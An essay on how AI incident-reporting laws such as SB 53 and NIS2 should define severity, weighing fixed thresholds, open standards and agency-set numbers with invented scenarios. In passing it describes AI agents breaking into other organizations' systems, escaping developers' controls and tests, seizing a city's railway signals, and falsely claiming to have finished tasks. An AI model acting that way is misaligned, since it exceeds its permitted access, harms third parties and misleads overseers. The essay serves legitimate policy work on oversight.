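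The United States had this problem in the 1990s, when its export controls defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary commercial machines soon passed the limit, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*. Later the measure itself became obsolete, so raising the limit no longer helped, and for several years the controls were "ineffective at best".

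SB 1047's drafters tried to prevent this. Their May 2024 version also covered any model that developers could reasonably expect to match one trained on 10^26 operations in 2024, whatever computing power it used. This would have kept efficient models in the law. The final version dropped that alternative and also required a model to cost more than $100 million, which would have let models drop out as computing became cheaper. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that the May version guarded against underinclusion and the final version against overinclusion.

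Inflation reduces the real value of a dollar threshold slowly and predictably. At 3 per cent inflation, SB 53's $1 billion threshold will be worth about $744 million in today's money in ten years, so the law will gradually cover smaller disasters. A drafter can fix this with one sentence linking the figure to a price index.

Fifty deaths will be as bad in 2036 as they are now, but more models may be able to contribute to them. A fixed death count would not need amending to cover those models, because more capable models will have a greater chance of exceeding it. The count therefore remains useful for risk assessments, even though it did not help in reporting the July breach.

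What open terms cover can also change over time. As companies give agents longer tasks with fewer checks, more conduct will fall within "no meaningful human oversight", which is probably what lawmakers would want. The exclusion for public information instead narrows what the Act covers. If someone posts a weapon protocol online, a model that repeats it no longer poses a catastrophic risk under the Act, no matter how much it helps an attacker.

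### Change and the right amount of detail

Kaplow also treats keeping the law current as a question of costs and information. A court applying a standard can consider current conditions, while a rule stays the same until lawmakers rewrite it. But precedents under a standard can also go out of date, and an up-to-date standard helps only the developers who can predict how a court will apply it.

In the invented example from earlier, a rule used for 60 assessments a year recovered its $5 million drafting cost in 1.6 years. If the rule has the same chance of becoming obsolete each year, it still pays for itself on average as long as that chance is below about 62 per cent. With six assessments a year, the chance would have to be below about 6 per cent. Rapid change is therefore a strong argument for a standard only when people rarely use the provision or when change is very fast.

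*On the Optimal Specificity of Legal Rules* (Vincy Fon and Francesco Parisi, *Journal of Institutional Economics*, 2007) treats specificity as a matter of degree and looks for the level that gives society the greatest net benefit. A detailed law takes lawmakers more effort to write, and the benefits come later, as people and courts use it. If the regulated environment changes quickly, there is less time for those benefits to justify the effort, so the best level of specificity is lower. In the model, the best level also depends on how specialized the judges are and how complex the regulated field is.

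In a simplified example with invented figures, a legislature can list two, six or twenty pathways. A longer list costs more to draft and saves more in legal costs each year, but the extra savings shrink as the list grows.

| Pathways listed | Drafting cost | Yearly saving | Net gain if the list lasts 2 years | 4 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2 million | $1.5 million | $1.0 million | $4.0 million | $13 million |
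| 6 | $4 million | $2.4 million | $0.8 million | $5.6 million | $20 million |
| 20 | $8 million | $3.0 million | −$2.0 million | $4.0 million | $22 million |

The longest list is best if it lasts ten years, the middle one if it lasts four, and the shortest if it lasts two. A legislature that expects new attack methods every couple of years should therefore not list every current method.

The parts of a real severity definition become outdated at different speeds, not all at once as in the table, so the best amount of detail can differ between them. The death threshold will last, so lawmakers can specify it exactly. Detailed descriptions of how agents escape their tests may be useless within a year or two, whereas "entered a system without its owner's permission" could stay useful much longer. That phrase is still fairly clear because it describes the result of the intrusion, not the technique.

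The model leaves out one reason to favour detailed definitions in incident reporting, which is that an agency needs reports to learn that the law is out of date. A short, vague definition may be easy to replace, but if developers interpret it narrowly, the agency won't see the incidents that would show the definition needs replacing.

### Who can update the definition

Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must assess recent developments every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend whether to update the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This requirement doesn't cover the definitions of "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident".

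Under the Act, the department's definition of scope should let people determine as early as possible, ideally before training a model, whether the law covers them. The test should be simple, and someone other than the developer should be able to verify the result. The department must also consult interested groups and consider similar thresholds in federal law and international standards.

These criteria would be useful for severity too, although "catastrophic risk" does badly on all of them. A developer can't finish estimating its model's risks before training, the estimate isn't simple, and outsiders can't easily check it. An incident trigger based on unauthorized entry would be simpler and easier to verify, since the system's owner could confirm what happened. Developers couldn't apply it before training, but nobody needs to know that early whether a future incident will be reportable.

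The department can only recommend changes, which the Legislature would have to enact. The California Assembly's committee analysis describes the department's role as guidance to the Legislature on which entities the law should cover. Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The Act does provide for updates to which entities it covers, but it schedules no review of how it defines the threats.

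Other laws go a little further. The European Commission can amend the AI Act's compute threshold and add benchmarks, and SB 1047 would have let a California agency change its compute thresholds, though not the $100 million cost threshold. In both cases, lawmakers let regulators change some of the criteria for which models are covered but kept the definition of grave harm for themselves. Lawmakers could similarly let an agency decide whether a new kind of break-in belongs on a list of reportable incidents without letting it change how many deaths count as a catastrophe, which is a less technical question.

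Delegating a definition to an agency doesn't guarantee quick updates, because federal agencies in the United States usually have to publish a proposed rule, take comments and respond to them before changing it. *Defining "Frontier AI"* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) collects estimates of six months to more than four years for issuing a rule. The average is 3.5 years at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and 1.5 years at the Department of Transportation. If the computing power needed for a given capability halves every year, it falls by a factor of about 11 in the time an average FDA rule takes. Small changes to a definition may take less time, and agencies can skip some steps for "good cause", such as an urgent threat to national security.

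Congress can also write definitions that change without a full rulemaking. Van Arsdale and Frazier cite the federal pesticide law, which defines "pest" to include any organism that the responsible official declares to be one. An AI law could let an agency declare new kinds of reportable incidents. Congress can also adopt an outside standard along with its future versions, as it did when it defined "drug" by reference to the United States Pharmacopoeia, whereas a federal regulation must specify a fixed version. A statute could refer to a published scale of AI incidents, but whoever maintained the scale would then largely decide what developers must report.

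A list can also name the exceptions to a rule. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, a chemical counts as new unless it appears on a list of substances already made in the United States, so each new substance is covered from the start. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* suggests that lawmakers could distinguish known from unknown AI models similarly. For incidents, a regulator could list familiar malfunctions that need no report, such as an agent failing a task and falsely claiming to have finished it, and require reports of any other escape from a developer's controls. New kinds of escape would be reportable by default, and the regulator could add to the list as it learned which kinds were harmless.

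SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to publish a yearly report on incidents, starting on 1 January 2027, but the report covers only critical safety incidents that the office has reviewed. Since the office treats the July breach as below the threshold, the Legislature could receive a report with few or no incidents after a year in which agents from several companies broke into other organizations' systems.

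## One set of harms under four ways of drafting

A legislature that wants developers to report severe AI incidents could define "severe" in at least four ways. The definitions below are illustrations and don't come from any actual law. Under each, a developer has 15 days to report a severe incident to a regulator. To keep the comparison simple, suppose nobody disputes the AI model's part in causing the harm.

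- Draft A, a fixed number: "A single incident is severe if it causes at least 50 deaths, or at least $500 million in damage to property or theft of property."
- Draft B, an open standard: "An incident is severe if it causes or threatens grave harm to people, the economy or democratic government."
- Draft C, an open standard with an agency's numbers: the wording of Draft B, followed by "Within one year, the agency must set numbers for grave harm. The duty to report begins when they take effect, and only incidents that meet them are severe."
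- Draft D, a presumptive number: the wording of Draft A, followed by "The regulator may depart from these numbers in a particular case if they clearly misstate how grave an incident is. It must publish its decision and reasons within 30 days of learning of the incident. If it finds the incident severe, the developer has 15 days from that decision to report."

Nobody can apply Draft C until the agency acts. Suppose it sets the threshold at 10 deaths or $250 million in losses of any kind, including lost sales. It adds together losses that have the same cause and occur within six months. It also covers any incident in which a model takes control of a system whose failure could kill 10 people. It sets no number for harm to democratic government, because its experts can't agree on how to measure it.

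Now take five invented events:

- A group uses a model to make a toxin, and one release kills 49 people.
- An AI agent's mistake takes a cloud provider offline for 30 hours. Customers lose $3 billion in business, but no data or equipment.
- A model commits 10,000 frauds of $50,000 each over four months, for a total of $500 million.
- A campaign uses a model to send millions of voters false messages tailored to their fears. Nobody can tell how many votes it changed.
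- An agent takes control of a city's railway signals for an hour. An engineer cuts it off before it changes anything.

| | A: fixed number | B: open standard | C: agency's numbers | D: presumptive number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49 deaths | No | Almost certainly | Yes | No, unless the regulator departs |
| $3 billion outage | No | Probably | Yes | No, unless the regulator departs |
| $500 million in frauds | Only if they are a "single incident" | Arguable | Yes | As in A, unless the regulator departs |
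| Manipulation of voters | No | Arguable | No | No, and a departure would be hard to justify |
| Near miss on the railway | No | Arguable | Yes | No, unless the regulator hears of it and departs |
| Who decides | The legislature sets the line, and the developer counts | The developer guesses, and a court may decide | The agency sets the line, and the developer counts | The legislature sets the line, and the regulator makes exceptions |
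| When | Before the event | After it, perhaps by years | Before it, once the agency has acted | Before most events, and within 30 days of learning of an exceptional one |

### Where the answers differ

Draft C covers more of these events than Draft A only because the invented agency set lower thresholds and counted more kinds of loss. An agency that set the threshold at 50 deaths and ignored lost sales would reach nearly the same results as Draft A. Even then, the agency could change its thresholds without a new statute.

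Draft A excludes the toxin release by a single death, which looks arbitrary. Any numerical threshold will narrowly exclude some events, but these may be few. Suppose that each doubling of the death toll halves the chance that an incident reaches it, and that reasonable people would put the threshold anywhere between 40 and 60 deaths. Only about 8 per cent of incidents with ten or more deaths would then fall in the disputed range. A more practical problem is that the toll can rise over time. If the fiftieth victim dies in hospital on the fortieth day, Draft A doesn't make clear when the developer's 15 days began.

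The outage is a better argument against a fixed number. It costs six times the $500 million threshold, yet Draft A excludes it because lost business isn't damage to property. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help, because the drafter chose the wrong kind of loss to count. A defender of Draft A could reply that the legislature can add lost business after the first such outage, and that until then every developer knows what it has to count. That reply is reasonable if outages come one at a time and do limited damage, but much less so if the first one is a catastrophe.

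The frauds total exactly $500 million, so Draft A's answer depends on whether they are a "single incident", the phrase that causes the same difficulty in SB 53. The agency in Draft C avoided the dispute with a rule specifying which losses to add together. A legislature could put the same rule in Draft A, so this problem comes from careless drafting and isn't a reason to avoid numbers.

Only Draft B might cover voter manipulation, since nobody has a numerical measure of it. Someone would have to decide whether a campaign to manipulate voters did "grave harm to democratic government", and officials who owe their jobs to the winner have an interest in the answer. This is a more serious objection to Draft B than the cost of legal advice. Its defenders can reply that the draft only requires a report and gives officials no power to stop a campaign, and that the developer's report may be the public's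 best chance of learning what happened. That reply would fail if the same definition also let officials block a model's release.

The drafts differ on the near miss because Drafts B and C cover an incident that "threatens" harm, while Drafts A and D require actual harm. A legislature could amend Draft A to cover any incident that "causes or could have caused" 50 deaths, but the toxin release might then qualify too, because a change in the wind could have killed one more person. The amended test would rely on an estimate of possible deaths instead of a count of actual ones. Draft C avoids most of this problem by describing what the model took control of, although someone still has to judge whether a failure of that system could kill ten people.

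### Principles first, rules later

Draft C divides the work of defining harm between a legislature and an agency. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to divide the work of setting safety requirements (what developers must do to make their models safe) among legislation, regulation and voluntary standards. A principle might say that advanced AI systems "should be safe and secure", while a rule might prescribe a particular testing protocol. A principle in this sense is close to a standard, but the paper emphasizes the company's role in interpreting it first.

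Drafters can treat specificity as a spectrum and choose a point on it for each requirement, rather than for a whole body of law. Regulations are more specific than the legislation they build on, and voluntary standards are more specific still. Under a rule-based approach, the legislation stays somewhat abstract, but the regulations and voluntary standards are fairly specific. Under a principle-based approach, the regulations stay abstract too, and the standards may be only a little more detailed.

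The upper limit on how specific a requirement should be depends on four factors: whether people understand the risk, whether it is clear what behaviour would reduce it, how much legal certainty matters, and whether the companies' incentives match the public interest. Four more factors help decide who should supply the detail: who has the expertise and information, how often the requirement will need updating, whose incentives fit the law's aim, and whether the higher body can supervise the lower one.

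Schuett and colleagues applied the questions to nine safety practices from a British government paper and concluded that most requirements should stay abstract for now. For example, a detailed protocol for testing models for dangerous capabilities could soon be obsolete because the methods are new, and a company usually knows best how to draw out its own model's abilities. The main exception was reporting to governments, because the useful categories of information are already fairly clear and companies may want to withhold that information to protect their intellectual property. Regulators can also write reporting rules themselves, without relying on standards bodies that industry may influence.

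They recommend starting with broad principles for the other requirements, along with close supervision by regulators and outside experts and an urgent effort to build regulators' expertise. Some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. The law should move towards rules as good practices emerge and regulators learn enough to describe them. Rules would be preferable sooner if effective safety measures already existed, if universities and others could improve them as well as companies can, and if legal certainty were a central aim. Regulators can also move from detailed rules towards principles, as American nuclear regulators did from the 1990s.

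Schuett and colleagues base their recommendations on seven assumptions and accept that a reader who rejects some of them may prefer more rules. They assume, for example, that developers' incentives differ from the public's, but admit that this could support either approach, because a company might exploit a vague principle or find a loophole in a precise rule.

They don't discuss severity definitions, so the last column of this table extends their reasoning to a threshold such as 50 deaths.

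| Question | Safety requirement | Severity threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Do people understand the risk? | Often not, so a specific rule may miss the danger | This matters for listing pathways but hardly at all for counting deaths |
| Is it clear what would reduce the risk? | Often not | Irrelevant, because the threshold prescribes no precaution |
| Who has the expertise? | Mostly developers | Developers have no special knowledge of how many deaths are grave |
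| Would a rule discourage better methods? | It might | No, because developers can still choose their methods |
| Do companies' incentives match the public's? | No, but this could favour either approach | No, and an open term lets a company judge whether to report itself |

Their argument for starting with principles is therefore weak for defining the amount of harm and stronger for defining the pathways. Their conclusion about reporting more directly supports using numbers, since a severity definition often determines what a company has to report.

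### Numbers for a "significant incident"

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), known as NIS2, uses the approach of Draft C in cybersecurity. It makes organizations in many sectors report "significant" incidents, which it defines in general terms as those that cause or could cause severe disruption or financial loss to the organization, or considerable damage to others. The directive left the Commission to add detail for certain digital businesses, such as cloud providers, search engines and social networks.

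The numbers are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024). An incident at one of these businesses is significant if it meets any one of several criteria, including these:

- It causes, or is capable of causing, a direct financial loss to the business of more than €500,000 or 5 per cent of its yearly turnover, whichever is lower.
- It causes, or is capable of causing, one death or considerable damage to someone's health.
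- An apparently malicious intruder gains access that could severely disrupt operations.
- A cloud service is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes.
- For more than an hour, a cloud service has limited availability for more than 5 per cent of its EU users or more than a million of them, whichever is smaller.

Smaller incidents count together if they happen at least twice within six months, have the same apparent cause, and jointly exceed the financial threshold. This rule resembles the counting rule in Draft C, but counts only the business's own losses. It wouldn't cover the 10,000 frauds, whatever the victims lost, unless they cost the business more than the threshold.

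These thresholds are far lower than SB 53's threshold of more than 50 casualties, because the law is meant to give early warning of ordinary cyber incidents as well as disasters. Some can also be checked quickly. If the 30-hour outage hit a European cloud provider, it would qualify after half an hour, long before anyone had calculated the $3 billion in lost business.

NIS2 took effect on 16 January 2023, according to Out-Law News, and the Commission adopted the numbers 21 months later, on 17 October 2024. This was the Commission's deadline and also the deadline for national laws. eco (2024), a German internet industry association, dates the draft to 27 June, so companies had about 16 weeks to study the proposed numbers before the final ones were adopted. According to Inside Privacy's *NIS2 Commission publishes long awaited draft implementing regulation*, a legal blog post, the level of detail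 would probably surprise many companies so late in the process.

Companies had wanted numerical thresholds. ECSO's *NIS2 Implementation Workshop Incident Reporting Voice of Industry* (2024) reports that industry said at a February 2024 workshop that the Commission needed to set clear thresholds, because companies, sectors and countries weighed the same effects differently. In its response to the draft, *public consultation Articles 21 and 23 NIS2 Directive*, the German trade association Bitkom welcomed a common European definition but wanted it to focus on actual impact.

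Other groups objected to the particular numbers. The objections below come from *Draft Implementing Regulation for the Application of Directive (EU) 2022/2555*, a position paper by the German industry federation BDI, and *Optimising NIS2 risk management and reporting compliance* (2024), by the European technology association DIGITALEUROPE.

| Subject | Draft | Objection | Final regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
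| Financial loss | €100,000 | Minor for a multinational, and hard to calculate within 24 hours | €500,000 or 5 per cent of turnover, whichever is lower |
| Cloud outage | More than 10 minutes | Too short, and length doesn't show how many customers suffer | More than 30 minutes |
| Reputation | "Considerable" damage | Doesn't specify how many complaints are enough | No such criterion |
| Death | One | Providers can't see how customers use their services | One |
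| Possible harm | "Capable of" causing | Ambiguous, and should be "likely to" cause | "Capable of" causing |

DIGITALEUROPE also wanted a year's grace period and a requirement that an incident meet at least two criteria. It feared that overreporting would divert companies and official incident response teams from real threats. It pointed out that the earlier EU threshold had been 5 million user-hours, so a half-hour outage counted only if it affected 10 million users. Under the new rule, a slightly longer outage counts even if the service has only 100 users. The new test is easier to apply but reveals less about the harm.

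An agency can also weaken a law by choosing convenient numbers, which is the best reason to distrust Draft C. After the consultation, the Commission made its financial threshold five times as high for most companies and its outage threshold three times as high. But this looks more like ordinary consultation than giving in to pressure, because the objections were public and some were sensible. The Commission also kept the single-death threshold and the phrase "capable of", although DIGITALEUROPE had asked it to remove both.

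Draft C also postpones the duty to report until the agency's numbers take effect, so developers would have no duty if the agency never acted. A legislature could prevent this by writing fallback numbers into the statute that apply if the agency misses its deadline. An AI agency may need fallback numbers more than the Commission did, because EU cybersecurity law already had reporting thresholds to revise. An agency's numbers can also become outdated, as the nuclear regulator's dollar figures did.

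### A number that a regulator can set aside

Draft D settles ordinary cases in advance and lets a regulator depart from the number in unusual ones. The EU's presumption about training compute works similarly. Schuett and colleagues describe another European version, the "presumption of conformity". If a company follows a standard from an officially appointed body, the law presumes that the company meets the corresponding legal requirement.

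A drafter also has to decide who may depart from the usual answer. The European Commission's NIS2 regulation applies some security requirements only "where appropriate", and lets a company skip one it considers inappropriate if it documents its reasons. This freedom makes sense for choosing a security measure, but a developer with the same freedom over a severity threshold would be judging its own incident. Draft D therefore lets only the regulator depart from the usual answer.

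Draft D works more like a rule the less often the regulator departs from the numerical thresholds. Suppose 100 incidents a year fall below them. If the regulator departs from the thresholds in two of those incidents, a developer that relies on them will be right 98 per cent of the time. If it departs in 30, the developer will be right only 70 per cent of the time and may need legal advice about every incident.

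The toxin release shows how restraint could break down. The regulator could reasonably argue that 49 deaths are as grave as 50, but the same reasoning would apply to 48, then 47, and after a few decisions nobody would know where the real threshold was. A legislature could address this by providing that closeness to the threshold is never a sufficient reason to go below it. The regulator would then have to point to something the death count leaves out, such as 300 survivors with permanent lung damage or a production method that others could easily copy.

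The outage would easily meet that test, because Draft A's numbers leave out lost business. The manipulation of voters probably wouldn't meet it. The regulator could say that the numbers also leave out harm to elections, but without evidence that the messages changed many votes, it would struggle to show that the numbers "clearly" misstate the gravity of the campaign.

The regulator also can't depart from the numbers for an incident it never hears about. Deaths and long outages make the news, but a railway operator and a developer might both prefer to keep an hour of lost control quiet. Draft D would therefore need a second, lower reporting threshold. For example, it could require a one-page notice whenever a model takes control of a system without the system owner's permission. The notice would add some paperwork, but it would let the regulator decide which near misses deserve a full report.

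Publishing reasons also helps the legislature see where its numbers fail. If the regulator departs from them for three outages in five years and cites lost business each time, lawmakers have good grounds to add lost business to the definition.
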